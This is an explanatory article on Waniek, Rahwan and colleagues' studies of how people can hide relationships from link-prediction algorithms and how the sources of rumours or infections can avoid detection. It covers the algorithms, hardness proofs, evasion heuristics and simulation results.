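# Talal Rahwan's work on hiding from link prediction and diffusion source detection

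## What are link prediction and source detection, and why would anyone hide from them?

Talal Rahwan, a computer scientist at New York University Abu Dhabi, works with Marcin Waniek and other colleagues on how people can evade the algorithms that analysts run on social networks. In *How to Hide One’s Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms*, Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2019) asked how someone can stop an algorithm from inferring a private relationship. They found that cutting contact with a few well-chosen acquaintances works better than making new ones. In *Social diffusion sources can escape detection*, Waniek, Holme and colleagues (2022) asked whether the person who started a rumour, a post or an infection can avoid being identified from how it spread. They found that the source usually can by removing a few connections. Both papers also include proofs that, in nearly every version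 of the problem, no known method can efficiently find the best way to hide.

### Networks and the two kinds of algorithm

A network consists of nodes, which here represent people or their accounts, and edges, which join pairs of nodes and represent friendships, phone calls or other contact. Suppose Ana knows Carla and Dev, Ben knows Carla, Dev and Eli, and Carla and Dev know each other. This network has five nodes and six edges. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so Ana has degree 2 and Ben has degree 3. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and Ana and Ben share two neighbours, Carla and Dev. No edge joins Ana and Ben, so the pair is called a non-edge. An outsider looking at the network can't tell whether they are strangers or are secretly seeing each other.

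A link prediction algorithm ranks the non-edges in the visible network by how likely each is to be a real edge missing from the data, or to become an edge later. Mainstream methods score each non-edge with a similarity index, assuming that people with more similar surroundings in the network are more likely to know each other. The simplest index counts shared neighbours. Ana and Ben score 2. Eli scores 1 with Carla and 1 with Dev, since Ben knows all three, and 0 with Ana. Ana and Ben therefore rank first, so if they are hiding a relationship, the algorithm identifies it as the most likely missing edge.

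Facebook uses link prediction to suggest friends. Waniek and colleagues note that online shops use it to recommend products, biologists use it to find interactions between proteins, and researchers have used it to look for hidden ties between criminals or terrorists.

Source detection tries to find where something that has spread through a network began. The analyst knows the network's edges and which nodes the spread has reached. One simple method counts, for each node reached, how many of its neighbours were also reached, and picks the node with the highest count. Suppose a rumour has reached everyone in the example except Ana. Ben has three neighbours who have heard it, Carla and Dev have two each, and Eli has one, so the method picks Ben as the most likely source.

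The thing that spreads could be a false news story, gossip or a virus in a computer network. Waniek and colleagues consider the application to infectious disease more speculative, because it depends on uncertain assumptions about how people would evade tracing and how officials would carry it out. They also note that these algorithms identify a node, such as a Facebook account, but not the person or organisation behind it.

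### The evader, the seeker and the ranking

Both studies involve an evader, who wants to hide a relationship or the fact of having started a spread, and a seeker, the analyst who runs an algorithm to uncover it. The pairing goes back to *Strategic Social Network Analysis*, a 2017 conference paper by Michalak, Rahwan and Wooldridge that proposed treating network analysis as a game between the two. They suggested developing the theory in stages, beginning with a seeker who does not suspect evasion and only later allowing the seeker to respond. The 2019 and 2022 studies both belong to the first stage, since the seeker runs a standard algorithm and accepts the result without question.

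Hiding here means falling in the seeker's ranking. If Ana stops being friends with Carla, she and Ben have only Dev in common, so their score drops to 1 and they go from sole first place to a tie with three other pairs. If Ben convinces the seeker that he never met Dev, he is left with two neighbours who have heard the rumour, the same number as Carla. But Ana and Ben are still on the list of candidate pairs, and Ben is still a candidate source.

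A lower position in the ranking helps an evader because seekers cannot investigate every candidate. One network in the 2019 study covers phone calls among 248,763 customers of a European telecom operator. It has 829,725 edges but nearly 31 billion possible pairs of customers, so a seeker can check only the unconnected pairs ranked near the top. Lists of possible sources are much shorter, and a seeker might investigate the top ten names or the top 1 percent. An evader hiding from source detection therefore has to fall further, relative to the length of the list, to be safe.

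### The best plan and a good plan

In each study, the evader has a budget, which is the maximum number of edges she may add or remove, and the problem is to find the best way to use it. Any single plan is easy to check by making the changes, rerunning the algorithm and reading off the new position, but the number of possible plans makes it hard to find the best one. Someone with 10 contacts who is willing to drop 5 can choose them in 252 ways, while someone with 100 contacts who is willing to drop 20 has more than 500 billion billion choices.

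Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem NP-complete if a "yes" can be confirmed quickly once somebody supplies a solution, and if the problem is at least as hard as every other problem of that kind. Here the problem is whether the evader can reach a given level of concealment within a given budget. "Quickly" means that the running time grows polynomially, or no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Nobody knows how to solve any NP-complete problem quickly, and a method that did so for one would yield quick methods for all of them.

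Waniek and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their 2019 paper that any attempt to find an optimal way to hide is "futile". Applying that conclusion to everyone would read too much into the theorem.

The theorem concerns methods that must work for every network and budget, however large, so a person with 10 contacts can still try all 252 plans.

The theorem gives the seeker little protection, because an evader seldom needs the best plan. Tomasz Michalak of the University of Warsaw, a co-author of the 2019 paper, discussed an earlier study in an interview for Science in Poland's *Hiding leaders in social networks?* He said that a simple rule that changes only the connections around the person who is hiding can work surprisingly well. The 2019 paper's simple rules, called heuristics, remove ties to people who also know the hidden contact, or add ties that push other pairs up the ranking.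 Simulations show how often such heuristics succeed on the networks tested, but they cannot guarantee success on other networks.

### From the data holder to the single member

Most earlier research on the privacy of relationships focused on data holders, such as a company that wants to share a network with outside researchers without exposing the people in it. The company can start by replacing names with codes, but an attacker with some background knowledge may still recognise individuals. Data holders can therefore also remove some real edges and add false ones. Some methods do this at random. Others aim for a property such as k-degree anonymity, under which every node has the same degree as at least k − 1 others, so that knowing how many friends someone has never narrows the search to fewer than k people. Too many changes make the data useless to the researchers.

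Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan (2020), in *Hiding in Multilayer Networks*, observe that this literature leaves all protection to the data holder and treats the members as passive. Rahwan's group asked what one member can do for herself. Her task is easier in one respect, because she need not care whether her changes make the network less useful to others. But she has much less power, since she usually sees only her own part of the network and can change little beyond her own ties. The group therefore concentrated on rules that an ordinary social media user could follow. The change also had a political reason, as Michalak and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that authoritarian governments, which typically censor social media, would enforce legal protections for privacy.

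### Reasons for hiding

Some people have ordinary reasons to hide. A friend suggestion may link a user to someone with extreme views, even someone she has never met, and make her look guilty by association. Analysts who uncover a relationship can also infer a person's private attributes from those of her friends. Waniek and colleagues list whistleblowing in an authoritarian society, disinformation and bioterrorism as cases where the source of a spread may want to hide, and the same mathematics applies to whistleblowers and propagandists.

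Staying off a social platform may not be enough to hide who you know. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, tested whether a platform could infer which non-members know each other. The platform would use the email contacts that members upload, which show which non-members they know, without those people's consent.

Since nobody can observe every acquaintance between people, the researchers took Facebook friendship networks from five American universities, treated some students as members and the rest as outsiders, and withheld the ties among the outsiders. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on four of the universities and tested it on the fifth. For each pair of outsiders who shared at least one member as a contact, it predicted whether the two knew each other, using only the pattern of ties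 around them. Heidelberg University (2012) reported that the method could predict an acquaintance correctly about 40 percent of the time under certain conditions. Any two people in the data had around a 2 percent chance of knowing each other, according to Communications of the ACM.

The "outsiders" in this experiment were actually Facebook users, so the result applies to real non-users only if their friendships have a similar structure. Katharina Zweig, one of the researchers, also said she did not know of any platform that made such predictions. Still, a twentyfold improvement over chance is large for predictions based on contact data alone. The errors are a concern too, since at 40 percent accuracy three out of five predicted acquaintances would be false. Self-protection is also difficult, because even a user who can unfriend people cannot edit the address book of someone who has already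 uploaded her details.

### How the two studies came about

Rahwan received his doctorate from the University of Southampton in 2007. According to his NYU Abu Dhabi profile, *Talal Rahwan*, he is now an associate professor, directs the Data Science and AI Lab, and is interested in AI and computational social science. Waniek, a University of Warsaw graduate, is the first author of both studies, and Rahwan is the last.

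Before studying how to hide links or the source of a diffusion, they studied how to hide a person's importance in a social network. Michalak told Science in Poland that reports about Chinese dissidents and internet censorship had made the group wonder whether bloggers and activists could do this. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) gave their answer in the preprint *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in 2018.

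Analysts often use centrality measures to find leaders. Besides degree, these include closeness, which is higher for people with short distances to everyone else, and betweenness, which is higher for people who lie on the shortest paths between others. The 2018 paper considers a leader who wants to score low on all three without losing influence, meaning the probability that something she starts will reach others. Finding the best plan is again NP-complete for closeness and betweenness, though lowering degree alone is easy. In the group's heuristic, Remove One, Add Many, the leader cuts her tie to her best-connected neighbour and introduces that neighbour to several of her least-connected ones. Cutting the tie lowers her centrality, while the introductions give her indirect routes to the lost contact and raise her neighbours' degrees, so that she stands out less. Two rounds were enough to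 disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position in a map of the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Under the same paper's rule for groups, members drop some ties among themselves and add ties to outsiders, which makes it harder for an algorithm that searches for dense clusters to recognise them as a community.

The next study, on hidden relationships, was *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Its first version appeared in September 2018, when Rahwan was at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, and *Scientific Reports* published it in August 2019. *Social diffusion sources can escape detection* (Waniek, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) appeared as a preprint in February 2021 and in *iScience* in August 2022. In earlier papers on evasion, the evader could mostly just add and remove edges. In this one, she could also add confederates, which are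 new nodes that draw suspicion away from her.

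## How can a person hide a relationship from link prediction?

In their 2019 study, Waniek and colleagues specify the network, the similarity index the seeker uses, the non-edges the evader wants to hide, which edges she can add, which she can remove, and her budget. The evader then looks for the changes within that budget that minimize a measure of exposure.

### Two measures of exposure

The study uses two such measures. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden pair scores higher than a randomly chosen other non-edge, with a tie counting as half. Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking. For a single hidden pair, it equals one divided by the pair's position, so tenth place gives 0.1. If other pairs have the same score, half of them count as ahead. For several hidden pairs, it is the average of the shares found by counting how many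 of the pairs down to each hidden pair's position are hidden.

The pair Ana and Ben began alone in first place, with an AUC and average precision of 1. After Ana drops Carla, the pair ties with three others and beats one. Its AUC falls to 2.5/4, or 0.625, and its average precision to 1/2.5, or 0.4.

In a large network, AUC and average precision can give very different impressions of how well a relationship is hidden. The telephone network has nearly 31 billion non-edges, so a pair ranked 31 millionth still has an AUC of about 0.999. That suggests almost complete exposure, although no seeker would get that far down the list. A fall from first place to thousandth could save the evader, but it would barely change the AUC, whereas average precision would drop from 1 to 0.001. Average precision is therefore the more useful guide for someone hiding from a seeker with limited time.

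### How the indices score a pair

All nine indices in the study start from the contacts that two people share. If N(x) is the set of x's neighbours and d(u) is the degree of u, three of the formulas are:

- Common Neighbours: |N(x) ∩ N(w)|, the number of shared contacts.
- Jaccard: |N(x) ∩ N(w)| / |N(x) ∪ N(w)|, the number of shared contacts divided by the number of people who know at least one of the two.
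- Adamic-Adar: the sum of 1/log d(u) over every shared contact u.

Adamic-Adar gives more weight to a shared contact who has few contacts. With natural logarithms, a shared contact with 3 contacts adds 0.91 to the score and one with 100 adds 0.22. Resource Allocation works in the same way but adds 1/d(u) for each shared contact u, where d(u) is u's number of contacts, or degree. The other five indices divide the number of shared contacts by a quantity based on the pair's own degrees: the square root of their product (Salton), their average (Sørensen), the smaller one (Hub Promoted), the larger one (Hub Depressed) or their product (Leicht-Holme-Newman).

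### Removing shared contacts

Closed-Triad-Removal (CTR) cuts the evader's ties to people who also know her hidden contact. Each such person forms a triangle with the two of them, and the seeker can see every side except the hidden relationship. For each tie the evader could cut, CTR counts how many of her hidden relationships would lose a shared contact. She cuts the tie with the highest count, then recounts and repeats until she reaches the limit on cuts or no cut would help.

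Suppose the evader, w, has friends A, B, C and D, and her hidden contact, x, has friends A, B and E. They share two friends, and five people know at least one of them, so their Jaccard score is 2/5. If w drops A, the score falls to 1/5, and if she then drops B, it falls to 0. But if she starts by dropping C, who doesn't know x, she and x still share two friends and only four people know at least one of them. The score rises to 2/4, which makes the hidden relationship look more likely.

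Waniek and colleagues prove in their preprint, one index at a time, that dropping a shared contact can never raise the hidden pair's score on any of the nine indices. Suppose w and x are the hidden pair, and w drops a contact they share. Under Common Neighbours the count falls by one, and under Adamic-Adar and Resource Allocation the sum loses a positive term. Jaccard's denominator does not change, because the dropped contact is still connected to x. In the remaining formulas, w's lower degree can shrink the denominator and so push the score up, but never by enough to outweigh the lost contact. If w had d contacts and shared n of them with x, the key inequality is (n − 1)/(d − 1) ≤ n/d, which holds because n cannot exceed d.

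However, the score may not change. If A and B were w's only friends, Hub Promoted would give 2/2 before she dropped A and 1/1 afterwards, so the score would not fall until she dropped B as well.

The theorem also covers only the pair that loses the shared contact. Suppose w is also hiding a relationship with y, whose friends are B and C. Dropping A helps hide the relationship with x but raises the Jaccard score of w and y from 2/4 to 2/3. CTR would drop B first, because B knows both x and y, and that lowers both scores. But its count leaves out side effects on other hidden pairs, so a later cut can help hide one relationship while making another slightly more exposed.

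To use CTR, w has to know who x's friends are. Waniek and colleagues consider the rule practical because Facebook shows users their mutual friends, but they acknowledge that an evader cannot count on having this information, especially if x isn't helping her hide.

### Adding contacts to raise other pairs

Open-Triad-Creation (OTC) adds new friendships for the evader and keeps her existing ones. The new friends are people who know many of the people she doesn't know, but none of her hidden contacts. Suppose w befriends F, who knows G and H but not x. Then w shares the contact F with both G and H, and F shares the contact w with each of w's old friends whom F hasn't met. All these pairs can now overtake w and x in the ranking. The hidden pair's own Jaccard score also falls, from 2/5 to 2/6, because w has another friend. If she had befriended E, who knows x, the score would have risen to 3/5.

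Under Common Neighbours, Adamic-Adar and Resource Allocation, adding a new friend like F does not change the hidden pair's score, so OTC can hide the pair only by raising other pairs' scores above it. OTC also depends on people accepting friend requests. Waniek and colleagues cite an estimate that 55 percent of Facebook users accept requests from complete strangers, but in the article's simulations evaders could befriend only friends of friends, who are more likely to accept.

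OTC takes far more computation than CTR. In the preprint's timing tests on a network of 100,000 nodes, with 100 relationships to hide and a budget of 400 changes, CTR finished within a millisecond, while OTC took almost three hours.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

The preprint proves that the evader's problem is NP-complete for all nine indices and both measures of exposure. The proof starts from 3-Set Cover, which is known to be NP-complete. This is the problem of deciding, given a collection of items and a list of groups of three items each, whether k of the groups together include every item.

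Waniek and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a social network with one person for each item and one for each group, and connect each group to its three items. They then add the evader, her hidden contact and some filler nodes, arranged so that the evader's score with the hidden contact equals her score with each item. The evader can only befriend groups, and at most k of them.

When she befriends a group, it becomes a contact that she shares with each of its three items, which moves her pairs with those items ahead of the hidden pair. No other pair changes places with the hidden one, so she hides best by choosing groups that together include as many different items as possible. For example, if she can befriend only two of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}, her best choice is the first and last, which put six pairs ahead of the hidden one. Any other two put only five ahead.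 A fast method for finding the evader's best plan in every network would therefore also solve every 3-Set Cover puzzle quickly.

This construction has a single hidden relationship and doesn't allow any ties to be removed. It shows that the general problem is hard, since the general problem includes cases like this one, but it doesn't show how hard it is to choose which ties to cut.

### Is looking for the best plan really futile?

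Zhou, Michalak and colleagues (2019) wrote a companion paper, *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks*, which shares five of the article's six authors. They let the evader only delete edges, and asked how she could minimize the total score of her hidden pairs.

They found that this problem is also NP-hard for all nine indices if the hidden relationships can form any pattern among any number of people. Their proof uses vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that touches every edge of a network. They imagine one person who knows everybody else and is the only contact that any hidden pair shares. Cutting this person's tie to a member of a hidden pair removes the only shared contact of every hidden pair that member belongs to. Hiding all the pairs with the fewest cuts therefore means finding a smallest vertex cover of the network they form.

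Hiding just one relationship is much easier. Zhou and colleagues show that a person can find the best ties to remove in linear time on all nine indices. Under Adamic-Adar and Resource Allocation, she cuts ties to shared contacts, starting with the least connected, because they add most to the score. Under Common Neighbours, the order doesn't matter. For the other six indices, the best plan also cuts only ties to shared contacts, and at most one tie to each. If both people in the relationship can cut ties, a short calculation gives the best way to divide the cuts between them.

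A group that wants to hide every tie among its members, such as a gang, can also do so efficiently if the seeker uses Common Neighbours, Adamic-Adar or Resource Allocation. In the general case under Common Neighbours, a greedy rule that repeatedly deletes the edge whose removal most reduces the total score achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the greatest possible reduction. For the other indices, the paper applies the same rule to a simpler upper bound on the true score, so the 63 percent guarantee applies only to that bound.

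CTR is optimal in one common situation, when w can cut only her own ties and wants to minimise the total number of contacts she shares with her hidden contacts. Dropping a friend reduces that total by the number of hidden contacts the friend knows, regardless of which other friends she drops. She should therefore drop the friends who know the most hidden contacts, which is CTR's rule.

Removing every shared contact from a chosen set of pairs is easier to plan than the general theorem suggests. *Manipulating Node Similarity Measures in Networks* (Dey and Medya, 2019) covers how to do this with at most k deletions. The problem is NP-hard, but the paper gives an exact method whose running time grows with 1.2738 to the power k, plus k times the number of edges in the network. For 20 deletions, the exponential part is only about 127. A faster approximate method never needs more than twice the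 minimum number of deletions. The problem becomes harder if the evader keeps a few shared contacts and only brings their total or maximum number below a limit. The paper gives strong evidence that no comparable method, fast whenever k is small, exists for these versions. They are still manageable in principle if the number of hidden pairs is small.

Neither paper contradicts the 2019 theorem, because both measure success by scores or shared contacts, while the theorem concerns position in the ranking. A cut can also change other pairs' scores, so the lowest score within a given budget doesn't always mean the lowest position. The difference largely disappears when the budget is large enough to cut every shared contact, since the pair then scores zero and joins the tie at the bottom of the list. A person with one relationship to hide and a few mutual friends can therefore work out what to do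 without a computer.

Hiding a relationship is harder if the seeker looks beyond shared contacts. Zhou and colleagues studied two measures that do this: Katz similarity, which counts routes of every length between two people but gives longer ones less weight, and average commute time, the average time a random walker takes to travel from one person to the other and back. Finding the best removals is NP-hard for both measures, even with a single relationship to hide, although the 63 percent guarantee holds for Katz. In simulations with both measures, their methods did significantly better than a rule that, like CTR, breaks as many triangles as possible.

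### The telephone experiment

Waniek and colleagues tested the simple rules at scale on the telephone network of almost 250,000 people. For each index, they picked ten evaders at random from customers with at least nine contacts. They gave each evader five different sets of three ties to hide, which made 50 trials, and allowed five changes in each trial.

CTR reduced exposure, while OTC had a negligible effect. Alternating between the two brought no extra benefit. OTC's failure is understandable in a network of this size, because a new contact who knows a few hundred people can raise the scores of at most a few hundred or so of the billions of pairs. OTC was effective on much smaller networks, but CTR still worked better.

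The preprint reports a different experiment on the same network, in which the evader made ten changes to hide one tie. The ties came from the 1,000 ranked highest by each index, so they were the ones most in need of hiding. CTR was effective as measured by both AUC and average precision. OTC had no effect on AUC and a limited effect on average precision, as one would expect if it moves a few pairs above a tie near the top of the ranking.

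Avoiding five people would be a large sacrifice for some of the evaders, though the article's abstract presents it as a small one. An evader with nine contacts would lose more than half of them, and if three of the nine are the ones she is hiding, she would have only one visible contact left. Most customers have even less room, since the network's average is under seven contacts each. The study sets the nine-contact minimum so that CTR cannot cut an evader off entirely, but it doesn't measure how losing the contacts would affect her. Its budget counts all contacts equally, whether the evader drops a sister or a plumber. Waniek and colleagues point out that removing an edge could just mean not making a phone call, so an evader might keep the friendship by meeting in person. This reading also matters if the seeker has older copies of the network, since later deletions wouldn't change those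 copies.

### Random changes, and larger networks

To check whether any five changes would have worked as well, the researchers also compared each heuristic with random choices from the same set of permitted changes, across all their networks. The heuristics did markedly better, and their advantage was greater for removals than for additions. The random changes often left the hidden ties more exposed than before, as when w dropped C. Even under Common Neighbours, where dropping C doesn't change the hidden pair's score, the pair can rise in the ranking because w's scores with C's other friends fall.

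Hiding was generally harder in larger and sparser networks. Waniek and colleagues tested this on artificial scale-free networks of 200 to 800 nodes with average degrees from 4 to 10, and saw similar trends in small-world and random networks. Sparsity probably matters because most pairs in a sparse network share no contacts, so a hidden pair with one shared contact still ranks above nearly all other pairs. An evader in such a network may therefore gain little until she has cut the pair's last shared contact.

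Waniek and colleagues find the trend "particularly alarming" because social media platforms are so large and sparse. But the artificial networks are tiny by comparison, so applying the trend to a platform with hundreds of millions of users is a long extrapolation. CTR also still worked on a telephone network about 300 times the size of the largest artificial network.

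## How can the person who started a spread avoid being identified?

Someone who started a rumour can't avoid being a suspect, because everyone the rumour reached is one. She can only try to make other people look more likely to have started it. Waniek and colleagues (2022) tested how far she can do this by changing the network after the spread has ended. Earlier work on anonymous messaging, such as Kairouz, Oh and colleagues (2016), instead hides the source through how the message spreads.

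### How the spread works

Most of the study uses the Susceptible-Infected (SI) model from epidemiology. A node is infected if the spread has reached it and susceptible otherwise. At the start, only the source is infected. In each round, every infected node infects each of its susceptible neighbours with probability p, and the process stops after T rounds. The main simulations use p = 0.15 and T = 5, so the source has about a 56 percent chance of infecting any given neighbour that no other node infects first. Infected nodes never recover, so the source is always among them, and the algorithms can rule out all uninfected nodes.

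The seeker sees the network and knows which nodes are infected at the end, but not who infected whom or when. Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Source Detection in Complex Networks* that even a complete snapshot of the infected nodes may be compatible with several sources, since different sequences of infection can produce the same final pattern.

### Seven ways to rank the suspects

Each detection algorithm gives every infected node a score and picks the node with the highest score as the source. Let I be the set of infected nodes, N(v) the neighbours of v, and d(v, w) the number of steps from v to w along edges between infected nodes. The two simplest formulas are:

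- Degree: |N(v) ∩ I|, the number of v's infected neighbours.
- Closeness: 1 / Σ d(v, w), summed over every w in I, or one divided by v's total distance to the infected nodes.

The other five are harder to calculate by hand:

- Betweenness adds up, over all pairs of other infected nodes, the share of the shortest paths between them that run through v.
- Eigenvector gives v a high score if its infected neighbours have high scores themselves.
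- Rumor counts the orders in which the spread could have travelled from v to all the other infected nodes along a tree of shortest paths.
- Random Walk follows a walker who starts at v and in each round either stays put or moves to a random neighbour, and it scores v by the chance that the walker never lands on an uninfected node (or zero if any infected node is more than T steps from v).
- Monte Carlo simulates many spreads from v and scores v by how closely the sets of nodes they reach match the real one.

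None of these scores is a reliable probability that v is the source. Rumor has the best theoretical basis, but Zhan and colleagues note that its count identifies the most likely source only under special conditions, such as an infinite tree in which every node has the same degree. Social networks contain many loops, so the count may not identify the most likely source in them.

### Hiding after the spread

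The evader can change her own edges. She might stop following someone, deny having met them, or stage a phone call to create a false connection. She can also add new infected nodes, called confederates. On social media, these could be bot accounts that repost her content. In an epidemic, a confederate could be an infected person whom she pays to lie about where he has been. Confederates connect to supporters, existing members of the network who are willing to accept the contact, whether or not they know its purpose.

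Suppose a rumour that v started has reached a, b, c, d and e. The edges among the six are va, vb, vc, vd, ab, bc, cd and ae. The table shows what happens when v removes her edges to a and b. A lower total distance means a higher Closeness score.

| Node | Degree before | Degree after | Total distance before | Total distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 4 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
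| b | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| d | 2 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 11 | 14 |

At first v ranks highest on both measures. After the two removals, c ranks highest on Degree, and a, b and c all rank above v on Closeness. v's shortest route to e used to take two steps, through a, and now takes four.

Adding a friend would instead make v an even more obvious suspect. The only friend of a friend she doesn't already know is e, and an edge to e would raise v's Degree to 5 and reduce her total distance to 5.

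She could also keep all her friends and add two confederates, each connected to both a and b. This would give a and b a Degree of 5 and a total distance of 9 each, compared with 4 and 10 for v, so she would rank third on both measures.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

In the formal problem, the evader is hidden if at least a given number of nodes score higher than she does. The infected nodes must also remain connected to one another, as they would be after a real spread from one source. In their preprint, Waniek and colleagues analysed both tactics against six of the algorithms, leaving out Eigenvector, and proved that 11 of the 12 cases are NP-complete.

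The exception is hiding from Degree by adding confederates, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. (The theorem is about confederates, although a table in the preprint's appendix lists edge changes as the easy case, apparently because its column headings are swapped.) The evader needs enough nodes with more infected neighbours than she has, and any infected neighbours will do. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the task between supporters and confederates. It chooses the supporters with the highest degrees, since they need the fewest extra edges, and connects them to confederates. It then connects the confederates to one another until they have enough neighbours too.

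Against Closeness, the location of a confederate's contacts in the network also matters. The proof starts from Dominating Set, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network contains k people such that everyone else knows at least one of them. In a row of five people who each know only those next to them, the second and fourth form such a set.

Waniek and colleagues start with any network of n people for which someone wants to solve this problem, and add the evader and some filler nodes. The evader has one confederate, who can connect to at most k of the n people and to nobody else. The evader is safe only if every other node scores higher than she does. The existing nodes all do, whatever she decides, so her safety depends on whether the confederate does too.

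The evader's total distance is 10n + 3k + 20. The confederate is one step from its own contacts, two steps from anyone in the original network who knows one of them, and three steps from everyone else there. If its k contacts form a dominating set, nobody in the original network is three steps away, and the confederate's total distance is 10n + 3k + 19, which beats the evader's by one. If even one person is three steps away, the confederate at best ties with the evader, which is not enough. A fast method for placing the confederate in any network would therefore also solve any Dominating Set problem quickly.

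The results on edge changes apply less directly to an evader who controls only her own contacts. Four of the six proofs allow changes only to edges between other people. Only the Betweenness and Monte Carlo proofs restrict the evader to her own edges. In the Betweenness proof, she is safe only if all the contacts she keeps know one another, because then no shortest path runs through her. Finding a large enough group of contacts who all know one another is a well-known NP-complete problem.

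### Which simple tactics worked?

Waniek and colleagues then tested simple rules in simulations. For each type and size of artificial network, they generated 100 networks and chose ten evaders in each. The evaders were among the 10 percent of nodes with the most contacts and had at least ten, partly so that they had enough edges to remove and partly because people who spread fake news tend to be well connected. Each evader could add 50 confederates, with three supporters each, or make five changes to her own edges. She could remove any of her edges but add edges only to friends of friends.

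Removing edges worked far better than adding them. Cutting ties to the neighbours with the highest degrees worked best and cutting ties at random came second, though the choice of neighbour often made little difference. The best rule probably worked because a well-connected neighbour gives the evader short routes to many other infected people, and stays prominent after she cuts the tie. Adding edges often exposed the evader more, as it did for v. Combining additions with removals was usually worse than removals alone.

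Confederates hid the evader best when they all connected to one another. In a group of 50, each then has at least 49 infected neighbours, so the confederates can fill the top of Degree's ranking. Connecting them to many different supporters, rather than all to the same few hubs, usually helped too. Betweenness and Rumor were the hardest algorithms for confederates to mislead, while Monte Carlo, Eigenvector and Random Walk were usually the easiest.

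To compare the two tactics, the researchers calculated how many confederates it takes to match the effect of one edge change. Against the Eigenvector algorithm, it took several in most networks and sometimes tens in scale-free networks, which have a few very well-connected hubs. Against some other algorithms, it took more than a hundred in certain scale-free networks. In sparse small-world networks, however, where contacts form tight local clusters, one confederate hid the evader better than one edge change did.

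This comparison counts each confederate as one unit, however many edges it has. Fifty confederates with three supporters each need 150 new edges, and connecting them all to one another takes another 1,225. The simulations also assume that every infected person except the evader will accept a confederate as a contact. Many people would ignore a stranger's request, so confederates would probably do worse in practice, which strengthens the case that removing edges is the better tactic. However, as in hiding a relationship, the evader can lose real contacts by removing edges, unless she only has to deny those contacts.

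The tactics did not always work. In the preprint's charts for the Rumor and Random Walk algorithms, white cells mark cases where every rule of a given kind made the evader more visible. An evader who doesn't know which algorithm the seeker uses therefore takes some risk, even though the researchers chose general rules with this uncertainty in mind.

### How much does the network hide by itself?

Some sources are hard to find even if they do nothing to hide. To separate this effect from deliberate hiding, Waniek and colleagues recorded each evader's position before and after she made any changes.

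A source who made no effort to hide was hardest to identify in scale-free networks. The spread can easily reach a hub, which may then have more infected neighbours than the source and attract suspicion instead. Dense networks also hid the source better than sparse ones, whatever their structure. Having more nodes helped in scale-free networks but made little difference in the other two types. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025), a survey, lists a detection probability of only 4 to 5 percent for the Rumor method on a power-grid network, so the algorithms can miss a source who isn't hiding.

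Deliberate hiding followed a similar pattern against the Eigenvector algorithm. It was most effective in scale-free networks, least effective in small-world networks, and generally more effective in dense networks than in sparse ones. Against other algorithms, higher density could make confederates more or less useful.

Even an evader who isn't prominent in the whole network can be exposed. When the researchers picked evaders at random from all the nodes, the algorithms ranked them about as high as before. Someone with few contacts still tends to be near the centre of the infected group, because the spread began with her. The removal and confederate rules helped these evaders too, though slightly less.

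In networks of 1,000 nodes, the source also usually became harder to find as the number of rounds increased, whether or not she tried to hide, so an investigator should start early. With more rounds, the benefit of removing edges grew faster than that of adding confederates. However, Zhan and colleagues caution that falling accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the evidence no longer contains the information needed to identify the source, because the method may be failing to use it.

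An evader usually also became better hidden when another infected person nearby used the best rules, though less than if she had used them herself. This effect tended to fade with distance. Confederates added by one of her own neighbours did little to hide her, because the shortest paths from these new nodes to everyone else were likely to pass through her.

### Weaker hiding in large networks

The main simulations used networks of at most 2,500 nodes. Waniek and colleagues also tested networks of 100,000 nodes with an average degree of 4. To save time, they ranked the evader among only 10,000 infected nodes: the 5,000 with the highest degrees and 5,000 chosen at random. They left out Betweenness and Random Walk, which cannot efficiently score only some of the nodes.

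Both tactics were considerably less effective at this size. In random and small-world networks, the evader usually started in first place, and in most cases the rules moved her down only a few positions, so a seeker who investigated ten people would often still find her. In scale-free networks, she started in the top 50 and could fall much further.

Waniek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "if the diffusion source tries to hide, it probably will succeed". This is too strong for large random and small-world networks, but more plausible for scale-free networks, a structure they note many real social networks have. A source's ability to hide on a large platform may therefore depend more on whether the network has hubs that draw suspicion than on how carefully the source chooses which edges to cut.

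### Real networks and real hashtags

The researchers next simulated spreads on real networks. One covers 302 students at the University of Queensland's St Lucia campus, with 1,149 edges between students who were in the same location at the same time, according to Wi-Fi records. A spread on this network could represent an infection that needs physical proximity. Another covers 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP, with 24,316 edges between users who had vouched for each other's encryption keys. A spread on this network could represent a security breach that passes between people who trust each other.

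The results mostly matched those for artificial networks. Removing edges and adding confederates could both lower the evader's position, although confederates were less effective against Rumor on the campus network. The preprint suggests that this is because the network is dense, so the trees Rumor builds in it are almost star-shaped, with most people only a step or so from the centre. On PGP and two other large real networks, the source was better hidden at the start than in the artificial networks, so finding a source may be harder in practice than in the main simulations.

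The Twitter test used real spreads as well as a real network. In an experiment published in 2017, Mønsted and colleagues created 39 Twitter accounts, gathered followers and launched eight hashtags that nobody had used before, including #getyourflushot and #turkeyface. Waniek and colleagues treated the first account to tweet each hashtag as the source, and every account that tweeted or retweeted it as infected. The network has 241,698 accounts and 366,539 edges, so each account is connected to about three others on average. Waniek and colleagues could not use Monte Carlo or Random Walk, because both require a known model of how the spread works.

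The rules that worked best in simulations also tended to be among the best here. Adding edges could again backfire, while removing edges and adding confederates rarely did. This is the study's most realistic evidence, and it shows that the tactics can work on a large, sparse network when the spread doesn't follow the SI model.

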